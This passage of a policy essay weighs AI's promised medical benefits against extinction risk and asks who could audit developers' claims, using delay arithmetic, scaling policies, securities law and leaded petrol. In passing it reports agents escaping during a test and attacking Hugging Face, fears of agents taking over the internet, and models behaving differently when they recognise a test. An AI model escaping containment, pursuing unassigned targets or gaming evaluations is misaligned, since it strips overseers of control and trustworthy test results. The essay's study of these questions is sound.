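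A head count also gives the death of an 85-year-old the same weight as the death of a child. Most people who die in a given year are old, and curing their diseases might give them ten more years on average. A year's delay would then mean 600 million lost years of life. If the same cures eventually added ten years to everyone's life, each person would lose about 50 years in an extinction (the 40 they can expect now plus those ten), or 415 billion in total. On this count, reducing the risk of extinction by 0.14 percentage points would be enough to justify the delay, even if the cures were certain to arrive at once. But if AI cured ageing, the people who died waiting would lose centuries, as would everyone in an extinction, and the required reduction would return to about 0.7 points.

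Other changes to the assumptions make delay harder to justify. If the catastrophe killed only half of humanity, a year's delay would have to lower its probability by 1.4 percentage points to be justified. Waiting could also bring new dangers, such as a war. And if nobody did any useful safety work during that year, people would die because of the delay without AI becoming any safer.

### Bostrom's two papers on delay

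Bostrom has approached this question in two ways, and the answer depends largely on whose lives are counted. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he considered a civilisation that could spread to other stars and support enormous numbers of people. Every year of delay means a year of those lives is never lived. But the stars will last for billions of years, so a short delay loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 1% of a billion years is 10 million.

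People who think we owe nothing to those who may never exist will reject this calculation. Acting on it would also place an extraordinary burden on those who do exist. At the present death rate, 600 trillion people would die over 10 million years of waiting to reduce the risk by one percentage point. In a 2016 book, Häggström discussed a similar claim by Bostrom, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. He wrote that the prospect of politicians taking this claim literally made him "extremely uneasy".

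In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks how long people alive now should wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. The head count gives a rough version of his answer, which is to keep waiting as long as another year would remove more than about 0.7 percentage points. If the risk starts at 10%, the best delay depends on how quickly researchers make progress:

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
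|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 10% |
| 20% | 5 years | 3.3% |
| 50% | 3 years | 1.3% |

Bostrom finds the same pattern in his more detailed model. Delays are longest when safety progress is moderate, because fast progress soon makes the system fairly safe and slow progress makes waiting pointless. Most delays are under ten years, unless the risk is very high and progress is slow.

He expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system becomes possible, because researchers could then study the actual system. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, then fairly fast for about a year, and much slower after that. He therefore often recommends developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

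This advice assumes that a company can safely contain a very capable system in the laboratory while studying it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped during a test, so a system can do harm before anyone decides to release it. Slowing down before models become that capable would avoid some of this danger.

Bostrom doesn't apply his point about slow trials to superintelligence, which his model assumes will lower death rates as soon as it succeeds. Superintelligence might well find ways to shorten trials, but if that took ten years, many of the people in his calculation would die first, and the case for accepting a high risk at launch would be weaker.

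Bostrom warns that pauses in AI development can go wrong. If governments imposed one too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. An exemption for national security could move AI development into secret military projects. Chips could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced abruptly once the pause ended.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". When Bostrom posted the paper on a forum, he said he had also meant to repeat the analysis for future generations but might never do so.

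The two papers make different moral assumptions, but both favour waiting at least a little while if the risk is substantial and safety research is going well.

### If others would build it anyway

If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would keep training models, so closing would remove only part of the danger. Amodei has relied on this point for years. But it also reduces the benefit Anthropic can claim. If the nearest rival is six months behind, Anthropic brings the cures forward by at most six months. On the most generous count, that would save 30 million lives, which is enormous but far fewer than a century of medical progress would save.

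Anthropic's stronger argument is therefore that it makes the whole industry safer. Amodei says that when new employees join because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It may have worked in September, when Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. But Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised.

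Amodei admits that being ahead helps Anthropic influence others but "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic's methods reduced the risk from 20% to 17%, but competition from Anthropic made everyone launch two years earlier and miss safety work, adding four points, the risk would be 21%. Nobody has measured either effect. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers would take larger gambles than is best for humanity. A method that made launching look safer could lead a reckless company to launch sooner.

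Every company can also make the same excuse, that another company would build the AI if it stopped. If five factories pour waste into a river, and the waste from any four would kill all the fish, each owner can truthfully say that the fish would die even if he stopped. But together the five are killing them. For frontier developers as a group, the question is what would happen if they all slowed down. They can't answer that one of them would build the AI anyway, so they have to point to someone outside the group, usually China.

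### China's dependence on American progress

Chinese developers might take longer to reach a given level of AI if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't learn from American models. Chinese developers can train their models on answers from American ones, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power.

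If American companies kept each new model private for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the American lead, and that limits on computing or on the use of AI in research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. The evidence is thin because nobody outside the Chinese companies knows exactly how much they copy.

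If these estimates are right and the gaps stay constant, a slowdown that delayed American companies by a year would leave them barely ahead of China. A two-year delay would probably let China overtake them unless China also slowed down or the United States did more to hold it back. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against the theft and copying of models.

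It is also unclear how bad a Chinese lead would be. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, and why Americans would remain in control of an AI powerful enough to bring it about. A Chinese lead might be very dangerous, but mainly because of the power it would give the Chinese government. A cancer drug discovered in China would work just as well for Americans, if the Chinese government allowed its export.

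### The slowdown Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue targets nobody had given it. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, having companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and trying to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

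Amodei wants "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, but he isn't asking companies to stop training them. He thinks the extra time could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

On the most generous assumptions, AI would cure everything at once, and 120 million people it could have saved would die during a two-year delay. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least 1.4 percentage points. If that chance is 10%, two years of research would need to remove about a seventh of it. Someone who expects the extra time to "greatly reduce" the risk should think the delay worthwhile even on these assumptions.

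By supporting a slowdown, Amodei accepts that some benefits may arrive later. His essay therefore implies that the present pace should be judged against a world where the same AI is built later and more safely. Going at full speed would bring the cures a year or two sooner than in that world. The century of medical progress would come in both cases, so it can't justify refusing to slow down.

Amodei gives another reason to use this baseline when he says that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. He rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If he is right, developers who cite the cures also have to show that they couldn't have obtained them at a lower risk by going more slowly.

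The measures he proposed in November would provide only part of the extra year or two. He suggested a law that would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day wait itself. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026):

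| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| A 60- to 90-day wait required by law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| A 14-day wait at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are median estimates from a very uncertain model, and they assume that the waiting periods apply throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland also estimated that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

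Lifland supports the waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. On the simple head count, a ten-year slowdown would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about seven percentage points to be worthwhile. It would be a reasonable trade for someone who put the chance at 20% and expected ten years of research to halve it, but not for someone who put it at 5%.

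Governments may make even a short slowdown impossible. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported Amodei's September proposal, but that President Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If neither government will cooperate, rivals may soon take the place of a company that slows down alone.

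Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a complete pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. Zvi, who credits the question to the writer Scott Alexander, asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. He suspects that Amodei would still want to build, because of the benefits and his confidence that it can be done safely. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but Zvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks the company would find out in time.

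## Who checks the benefit claims

Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if AI proved too dangerous depends on somebody discovering the danger in time. The net-benefit defence has a similar weakness, because the benefits might turn out much smaller than promised, and this might go unnoticed until after people had taken the risk.

An independent checker needs competence and the power to act on the findings, as well as access and no stake in the result. Suppose a company says its new water filter prevents 1,000 illnesses a year. A checker must be able to take samples, know how to test them, earn nothing from a good result and be able to make the company withdraw a false claim. A chemist employed by the company has the samples and the skill, but she may lose her job if she reports bad news. A newspaper can print what it likes but can't enter the factory. A university laboratory might buy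 a filter and show that it doesn't work, but the company could carry on selling it.

### Why drug makers have to prove benefit

Since 1938, American law has required drug companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe before selling it. Since 1962, they have also had to show that it works, with "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies. Congress added this requirement after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States.

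A rule about effectiveness was a reasonable response to thalidomide, even though the drug's main fault was that it was dangerous. Doctors can't judge whether a danger is worth accepting unless they know what the drug does for patients. A 1% chance of liver failure may be acceptable in a drug that cures cancer, but not in one that does nothing.

The law also made the FDA review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051, nearly a third, ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of the ineffective ones for years, and presumably plenty of patients thought they had helped. Most of the people selling and prescribing them probably believed they worked.

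The FDA comes close to meeting all four conditions. It sees the trial data, employs doctors and statisticians, and can refuse approval. It doesn't share in a drug's profits, though fees from drug companies pay for much of its reviewing. It still makes mistakes, such as approving Vioxx.

Requiring proof can also harm patients. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs and had cost patients more than it saved them. Some of the missing drugs were presumably useless, but others may have been good medicines whose makers couldn't afford the trials.

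Most products don't need proof of their benefits. A bookseller doesn't have to show that a novel does anyone any good, because readers can judge for themselves and lose only the price of the book. Someone who pays for Claude to write software can also see whether the software works. But an epidemic that a model helped to start could harm people who were never customers. If the developer says future cures justify exposing them to that danger, someone acting for them should be able to test the claim.

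British nuclear law already works roughly like this. Before anyone may adopt a new type of practice that exposes people to radiation, a minister must decide that its economic, social or other benefits justify the harm it may do to health. In 2010 the energy secretary made that decision for two new reactor designs. The energy secretary, rather than the manufacturer, made the final judgement even though the power stations did not exist yet and their benefits could not be tested in anything like a clinical trial.

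### What the AI laws ask for

No major AI law contains a similar rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act as requiring frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A developer can comply with all three without showing that its model does more good than harm.

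The EU law will require companies that sell software for sensitive purposes, such as sorting job applicants, to state how accurate the software is. This is useful to employers, but even very accurate sorting might not make society better off.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had gone further in June by proposing mandatory testing of frontier models. Mandatory tests could give outsiders better access and more power than they have now, but testing how dangerous a model is can't show whether its benefits are worth the danger.

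Drug regulators will eventually check the most valuable of the promised benefits. If Claude designs a cancer drug, the FDA will require the same evidence as for any other drug. A successful trial would show that the drug works, but not that finding it required a frontier model. Approval would also come years after the developer had taken the risk.

It may be reasonable to leave benefits out of a safety law. If regulators kept the chance of catastrophe close to zero, nobody would need to know how many lives AI might save, just as airlines don't have to prove that their passengers' trips are worthwhile. Leaving benefits out matters when a developer admits that the risk is substantial and wants to continue anyway.

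### How Anthropic weighs benefits against risks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks and decides whether to train or release models. In it, Anthropic writes that it aims, on behalf of the whole world, to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs".

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must describe what the company's models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It must also contain a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic says whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why.

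The policy doesn't say how to measure the benefits, or require Anthropic to estimate how many lives its models will save, by when, or compared with what. It is much more exact about one of the dangers, automated AI research. Anthropic will treat the threshold for this as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research by AI seems to have doubled the pace of progress. A footnote defines doubling. If progress normally makes AI training nine times more effective in a year, double the pace would make it 81 times (nine times nine) more effective. Since Anthropic can define a doubling of AI progress this carefully, it could also define what it would count as a large benefit to medicine.

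Anthropic has to write a fuller "benefits analysis" only if it has concluded that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and is defending its decision partly by pointing to the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway. The analysis must then cover "the benefits, if any" of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones, including for its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and public policy. Anthropic could perhaps meet this requirement by describing its influence on other companies, without mentioning any benefit to patients.

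This comparison with rivals is new. According to Anthropic, earlier versions of the policy committed it to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It changed this because a careful company that stopped alone might leave the pace of development to the most careless ones. Benefits mattered little under the old rule, since Anthropic wasn't supposed to proceed at an unacceptable risk however many people it might cure. The new rule allows it to proceed when the total risk is high, so the size of the benefits matters more.

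Anthropic still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of its rivals with a highly capable model, until it either can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained or loses its lead. It also promises to admit when a model poses a large absolute risk, even if its own contribution to the industry's total risk is small. These are real restraints, and readers can check the Risk Reports for the admission.

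### Who approves the judgement

The same company that will earn money from a model decides whether the model's benefits justify its risks. The table shows who takes part under Anthropic's policy:

| Who | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The whole report and comments from staff | Approve it and decide whether to go ahead |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report, staff comments and the decision | Must approve the report themselves if the comparison with rivals plays a major part |
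| At least 200 employees | The whole final report | Raise concerns, anonymously if they wish |
| External reviewers, when required | Nearly the whole report | Publish their disagreements |
| The public | A version with redactions | Criticise it |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most independent body in this arrangement. Anthropic told investors that it intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, and that the trustees choose directors who will make up a majority of the board. But thezvi writes, from his reading of the S-1, that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

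External review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information an outside safety researcher would need. Anthropic seems to reason that readers can judge a complete report for themselves. But a model might help with a biological weapon long before it could replace Anthropic's researchers, and a heavily redacted report on that model would not need external review unless the trust asked for it. In February 2026 Anthropic said none of its models yet required external review and that it was running pilots.

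To keep its reviewers independent, Anthropic bars them from owning a stake in the company, having close personal ties to anyone there, or depending entirely on it and similar firms for their livelihood. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. They may publish anything except secrets such as the details of a model's design, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

The reviewers lack power and may hear of a decision late. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have reviewers finish before the board looks at the report. For now, a reviewer's objection could arrive after customers have been using the model for a month.

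The reviewers also have a narrow task. Anthropic asks them whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree with its key claims and how to reduce the risks further. They must be experts in testing AI for dangerous abilities, but they don't have to know about medicine or economics. A reviewer could treat the risk-benefit determination as a key claim and ask how many extra years of life Anthropic had assumed, but she would have to think of the question herself. About once a year, another outside firm will check whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

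Anthropic writes that the best solution for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. The third parties could judge arguments about benefits in the same way.

Anthropic also has a legal duty to report on its public benefit, which comes closer to an estimate of benefits than anything in its policy. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. At least every two years, it must tell shareholders its goals for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress and the facts about that progress. It chooses the standards itself and doesn't need an outsider to confirm the facts.

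Shareholders can sue if the directors fail to balance these interests. In a listed company, holders of $2 million worth of shares can sue, which is about 24,000 shares at the $83 offer price that Business Today reported. They would probably lose unless the directors had a conflict of interest or had made a decision that no sensible person would approve. People who might die in a catastrophe can't sue under this rule unless they own shares.

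### Other companies and outside testers

Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its own within a few months of its first version. The 2025 versions of both frameworks listed AI abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and matched them with safeguards. Neither required the company to calculate the value of the benefits. Anthropic is more open than its rivals here, since it at least promises to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

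Outside testers mostly study danger too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examines whether models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether they might escape human control. It relies on developers to give it early access and can't block a release. The best-known figures from METR, an American non-profit, measure how long a task AI models can complete on their own. Such a task could be a step towards a cure or a cyberattack, so the figures don't show how much good a model does.

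In 2025, though, METR checked a claim about benefits. It recruited 16 experienced programmers, collected 246 real tasks from the software projects they worked on, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks had taken them 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

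The result is out of date as a guide to what AI can do, because the programmers used models from early 2025. They also knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. But the result is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them. These programmers were skilled, had just finished the work and had no obvious motive to exaggerate the software's benefits, yet they were wrong even about whether it had helped. Altman reports that scientists feel two or three times more productive, but this should be checked by timing their work.

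### How outsiders could test AI research

Outsiders could test a claim about science in a similar way. Suppose a developer says its agents can do original AI research. Independent researchers could give the agents the questions from 20 papers that other scientists had finished but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Those scientists would then judge the results.

Researchers who have written a paper know better than almost anyone what would count as a good answer to its question, and they can spot an experiment that runs perfectly but doesn't answer the question. Someone who measured only how much working code the agents produced might count that experiment as a success.

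But the authors would have a stake in the judgment, since a researcher who has spent a year on a question may be slow to admire a different answer. A stricter test would have judges rate a mix of papers by agents and by human scientists without knowing who wrote which. The number of papers also matters, because agents that could answer a third of such questions would fail on both papers in a two-paper test 44% of the time, but would almost never fail on all 20 in a 20-paper test. Even a good result would be little evidence of how agents would do in medicine, because AI research needs no cells, animals or patients and should be one of the easier sciences for an AI agent.

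### Securities law as a check on promises

Securities law is the one set of rules that makes an AI developer answer in court for what it says about its future, although it wasn't designed to test whether AI will cure diseases. It has led Anthropic to write about its risks at length. The company's S-1 ran to 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, while SpaceX's risks took up 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's. A later version reached 97 pages, with an 18-point summary, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*.

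NDTV Profit reports Anthropic's disclosure that some models behaved differently when they seemed to recognise a test. Boston 25 News quotes the company's warning that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Both statements are valuable evidence on whether anyone, inside or outside the company, can check what a model will do.

But a prospectus describes dangers to the investment. In the passages that Boston 25 News quotes, Anthropic repeatedly says that safety incidents "could adversely affect our business". Such a document would mention mass deaths because of the lawsuits, new regulations and lost customers that would follow.

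American law treats a company's statements differently depending on where it makes them. If the registration statement for a share sale contains an important falsehood, or misleads by omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and banks that helped with the sale may also be liable unless they investigated properly. All of them therefore have a strong reason to qualify the company's claims, for example by writing "potentially curing" instead of "curing".

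A recorded roadshow video isn't normally part of the registration statement, but buyers can still sue over a misleading one unless the seller shows that it took reasonable care. Anthropic (2026) said when announcing its roadshow that it would make the offering "only by means of a prospectus", which directs investors to the more cautious document. But its website offered both the prospectus and the video, with the founders' letter, in which they hope that AI "could" bring cures within reach "if managed well", just above the 11-part video. An investor with half an hour to spare would probably watch the video rather than read the prospectus.

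Courts also distinguish statements of fact from opinions and vague enthusiasm. "Our drug passed its trial" is a statement of fact, and the company can be held liable for it if the drug failed. Lawyers call "We are building a healthier world" puffery, and courts usually dismiss complaints about such statements because no sensible investor would rely on them. Vague promises are therefore legally safer for a company than precise ones. A developer that promised 20% fewer cancer deaths by 2032 would be easier to sue than one that promised to transform medicine, although the first promise would be far more useful to the public.

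Amodei's forecast that several diseases would be relics in less than a decade has a deadline, but he said "I think", which makes it an opinion. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court ruled that an opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out wrong. But a company can be liable if it didn't hold the opinion, or if it hid facts about the opinion's basis that investors would have wanted to know. If a chief executive predicted a cure within ten years and hid that his own scientists had told him it would take at least 30, investors would have a much better case than if he had honestly disagreed with experts outside the company.

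A 1995 law gives companies extra protection from lawsuits over their forecasts if they attach proper warnings, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings. Courts apply a similar doctrine that does, so 97 pages of warnings would still help Anthropic defend its forecasts.

Time limits on lawsuits protect the company even better. Investors have at most three years to sue over a misleading registration statement or prospectus, and at most five to sue for fraud. Anthropic sold its shares in November 2026, so the last of these deadlines falls in November 2031. The video's forecast that cancer will become a relic runs until November 2036, so every investor will have lost the right to sue over it by the time anyone can say for certain whether it came true.

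To bring a claim, investors must also have lost money. If Anthropic's shares tripled because companies bought Claude to write software, while cancer remained just as common, shareholders would have no claim. Neither would a patient who had supported rapid AI development because of the forecast but had bought no shares. So securities law may restrain false statements about a company's present results, such as a discovery that never happened, but it is a poor way to test a promise about medicine in the 2030s.

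### What a benefit audit would need

A proper audit would start with a claim that the developer had fixed in advance. An auditor could test "laboratories that use our next model will complete at least 20% more successful experiments in a year than laboratories that use our current one", but "our next model will help biologists" is too vague. The current model is the right baseline because Anthropic has already released it, so only the benefits that the next model adds could justify its risks.

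Developers could choose by lottery who gets a new model first. They often ration access already. NDTV Profit reports, for example, that Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. Suppose 200 trustworthy laboratories apply for early access. The developer gives the new model to 100 chosen at random, and the rest keep the old one for a year. Scientists who don't know which laboratory had which model then count the confirmed discoveries. If laboratories with the old model made 100 and those with the new one made 150, about 50 could be credited to the new model. If the totals were 100 and 115, the difference could easily be luck. The best feature of the discredited study of materials scientists was that it described much the same design.

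Even a lottery would miss some effects on the laboratories without the new model. If laboratories with the model published first, they might take discoveries that the others were about to make, and the lottery would exaggerate the benefit to science as a whole. If they shared their methods with everyone, the lottery would understate the benefit.

Auditors would also need records of failed attempts. A developer that publicises five discoveries may have made 5,000 attempts, and the public should know about the other 4,995. For disputed discoveries, such as the enzymes that the Copenhagen group had already found, auditors would need the instructions that scientists gave the model and a record of what it had learned from other people's work. Developers would object that these are trade secrets, but tax inspectors and financial auditors routinely see trade secrets and must keep them confidential.

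A developer's own laboratory can't check the developer's benefit claims. Anthropic has built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Anthropic Sets Up Biology Lab To Ramp Up Its AI Drug Plans*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. One of Reuters' anonymous sources said the company wanted to tackle neglected diseases before staff and the public lost faith that AI justified the loss of jobs and possibly lives. That is an understandable reason to do good research, but it makes the company a poor judge of whether the research succeeded.

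Developers should not choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accountants Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its books and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed Enron's debts, and both firms collapsed soon afterwards. A public body could instead collect a fee from every frontier developer and appoint the auditors.

Finally, someone would have to act on the result. The strongest power would be like the FDA's power to keep a product off the market until its maker has proved its value. This might be too strong for a general-purpose model, which has thousands of uses and can't undergo a trial for each. A regulator could instead have the milder power to control what developers claim about their models, as the FDA does with drug companies. A developer could still sell its model for writing software, but it couldn't cite cures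 for cancer as a reason to accept a catastrophic risk until an auditor had agreed that the forecast was reasonable.

### Whether anyone can audit the future

Developers have a serious objection to all this, because the benefits they care about most would come from systems that don't exist and so can't be put through a trial. A regulator who asked in 1975 for proof that personal computers would make people more productive would have received none. If auditors counted only proven benefits, important inventions would score zero when people had to decide whether to allow them.

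AI models also improve faster than researchers can finish careful studies of them. Anthropic says it supported a large laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with biological work, but that more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. A two-year study of how a model helps hospitals would have the same problem.

These are good reasons not to demand the kind of proof that drugs need, but they don't show that developers should be free from any check. The catastrophes also lie in the future, yet Anthropic publishes assessments of them every few months, with evidence, reasoning and an overall judgement. It could do the same for the benefits. If developers can't know anything about the benefits in advance, they can't know that the benefits are large enough to justify the risk.

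Dated forecasts also let people check a forecaster's judgement before the main prediction falls due. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but didn't specify whose code he meant. In October he said this was now true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, while critics pointed out that it wasn't true of programmers in general. A fair scorer would probably have marked the forecast wrong for the industry but impressively close for a few companies. Agreeing in advance on whose code to count, and who would count it, would have settled the dispute.

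If forecasters give probabilities, others can score them. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave 80% to an event scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who knows nothing can say 50% every time and always score 0.25. A forecaster who always says 80% will beat that only if more than 65% of the events happen, so exaggerating worsens her score.

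One forecast proves little about a forecaster's accuracy. If someone gives a 70% chance to each of five unrelated events and only two happen, she may have been unlucky, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 16% of the time. If only ten of 20 such events happen, that figure falls to about 5%. Developers would therefore need to publish dozens of forecasts with near deadlines, rather than a single forecast about 2036.

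The forecasts should also cover the field in which the benefits are promised. Someone who predicts software progress well may know little about how tumours resist drugs. Anthropic could publish its probability that a molecule designed mainly by Claude will enter a human trial by the end of 2028, that it will pass phase 2 by 2031, and that regulators will by then have accepted an early sign of slower ageing as a substitute for evidence of longer life. If most of these things didn't happen, investors and governments would have a reason to doubt the forecast about relics five years before its deadline, while developers were still deciding how powerful to make the next models.

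## Comparison with leaded petrol, asbestos and Vioxx

Nobody can yet check a forecast about 2036, but some older promises have had decades to come true. Companies defended leaded petrol, asbestos and the painkiller Vioxx by pointing to their benefits. Each product did have benefits but also harmed a great many people.

### Leaded petrol as a "gift of God"

A petrol engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air, then lights it with a spark. Compressing the mixture more gets more work from each gallon, but it made ordinary 1920s petrol burn too suddenly. This problem, called knock, made a hammering noise and could damage the engine. In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a tiny amount of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped the knock. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell it.

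Tetraethyl lead is also a severe poison. In October 1924 it drove workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey violently insane, and five of them died. Ethyl had already suspended sales when the US Surgeon General held a conference on 20 May 1925 to discuss whether the fuel endangered the public.

Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, argued that the benefits of leaded petrol outweighed its risks. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records that he called the lead an "apparent gift of God" that might make a gallon of petrol go 50% further, and eventually 100%. Ethyl's president, Charles Kettering, expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons that year. With a 50% gain, the same journeys would need only 8 billion. Many people feared that oil would soon run out, so this would have been a large benefit.

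Howard promised a saving of 50%, but most of it depended on engines that carmakers had yet to build. Kettering explained that the new fuel only removed an obstacle to higher compression, and that his researchers had not yet changed the engine. Carmakers did later raise compression, but they used much of the gain to make vehicles heavier and faster. According to a 2009 paper by Michael Sivak and Omer Tsimhoni, American vehicles averaged 14 miles per gallon in 1923 and 11.9 in 1973. Mileage might have been even lower without lead, but drivers never saw the promised 50%.

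The most persuasive support for leaded petrol came from a naval officer, Commander Wilson, who had no financial interest in it. He told the conference that leaded aviation petrol was the only satisfactory fuel the Navy had, and that its danger was small compared with that of fires and crashes. He may well have been right about military aircraft, but that would justify supplying the fuel only to a few thousand trained men, not burning it on city streets.

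### The alternatives to lead

In April 1925 Thomas Midgley, who had led the research at General Motors, told chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could prevent engine knock. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, refused to believe it. At the conference she recalled that Britain had coated its warplanes with a varnish containing the solvent tetrachlorethane, which poisoned about 92 workers and killed 12. British chemists found a substitute in 1917, during the war.

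General Motors already knew of substitutes for lead. In *Ethyl*, Kovarik (2005) describes a 1922 paper in which Midgley wrote that alcohol and benzene reduced knock. Petrol containing 10% to 20% alcohol worked as well as petrol with lead, and drivers in many other countries used such blends. Some months after the conference, Howard wrote privately to Kettering that benzene blends prevented knock as well as Ethyl's fuel or better.

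Lead's one real advantage was its price, since about a penny's worth treated a gallon of petrol. Blending 10% alcohol into all American petrol would have taken 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol a year, which farmers and distillers could not have supplied at once. Benzene, another alternative, is also poisonous. Ethyl could therefore have argued that the alternatives were more expensive or scarcer. Instead it said that there were no alternatives, which meant comparing leaded petrol with petrol that made engines knock and crediting lead with the whole difference.

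### Who studied the danger

Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau told Howard that the lead was no gift of God to the 11 men it had killed or the 149 it had poisoned. She also persuaded the conference to resolve that the government should pay the full cost of the coming investigation.

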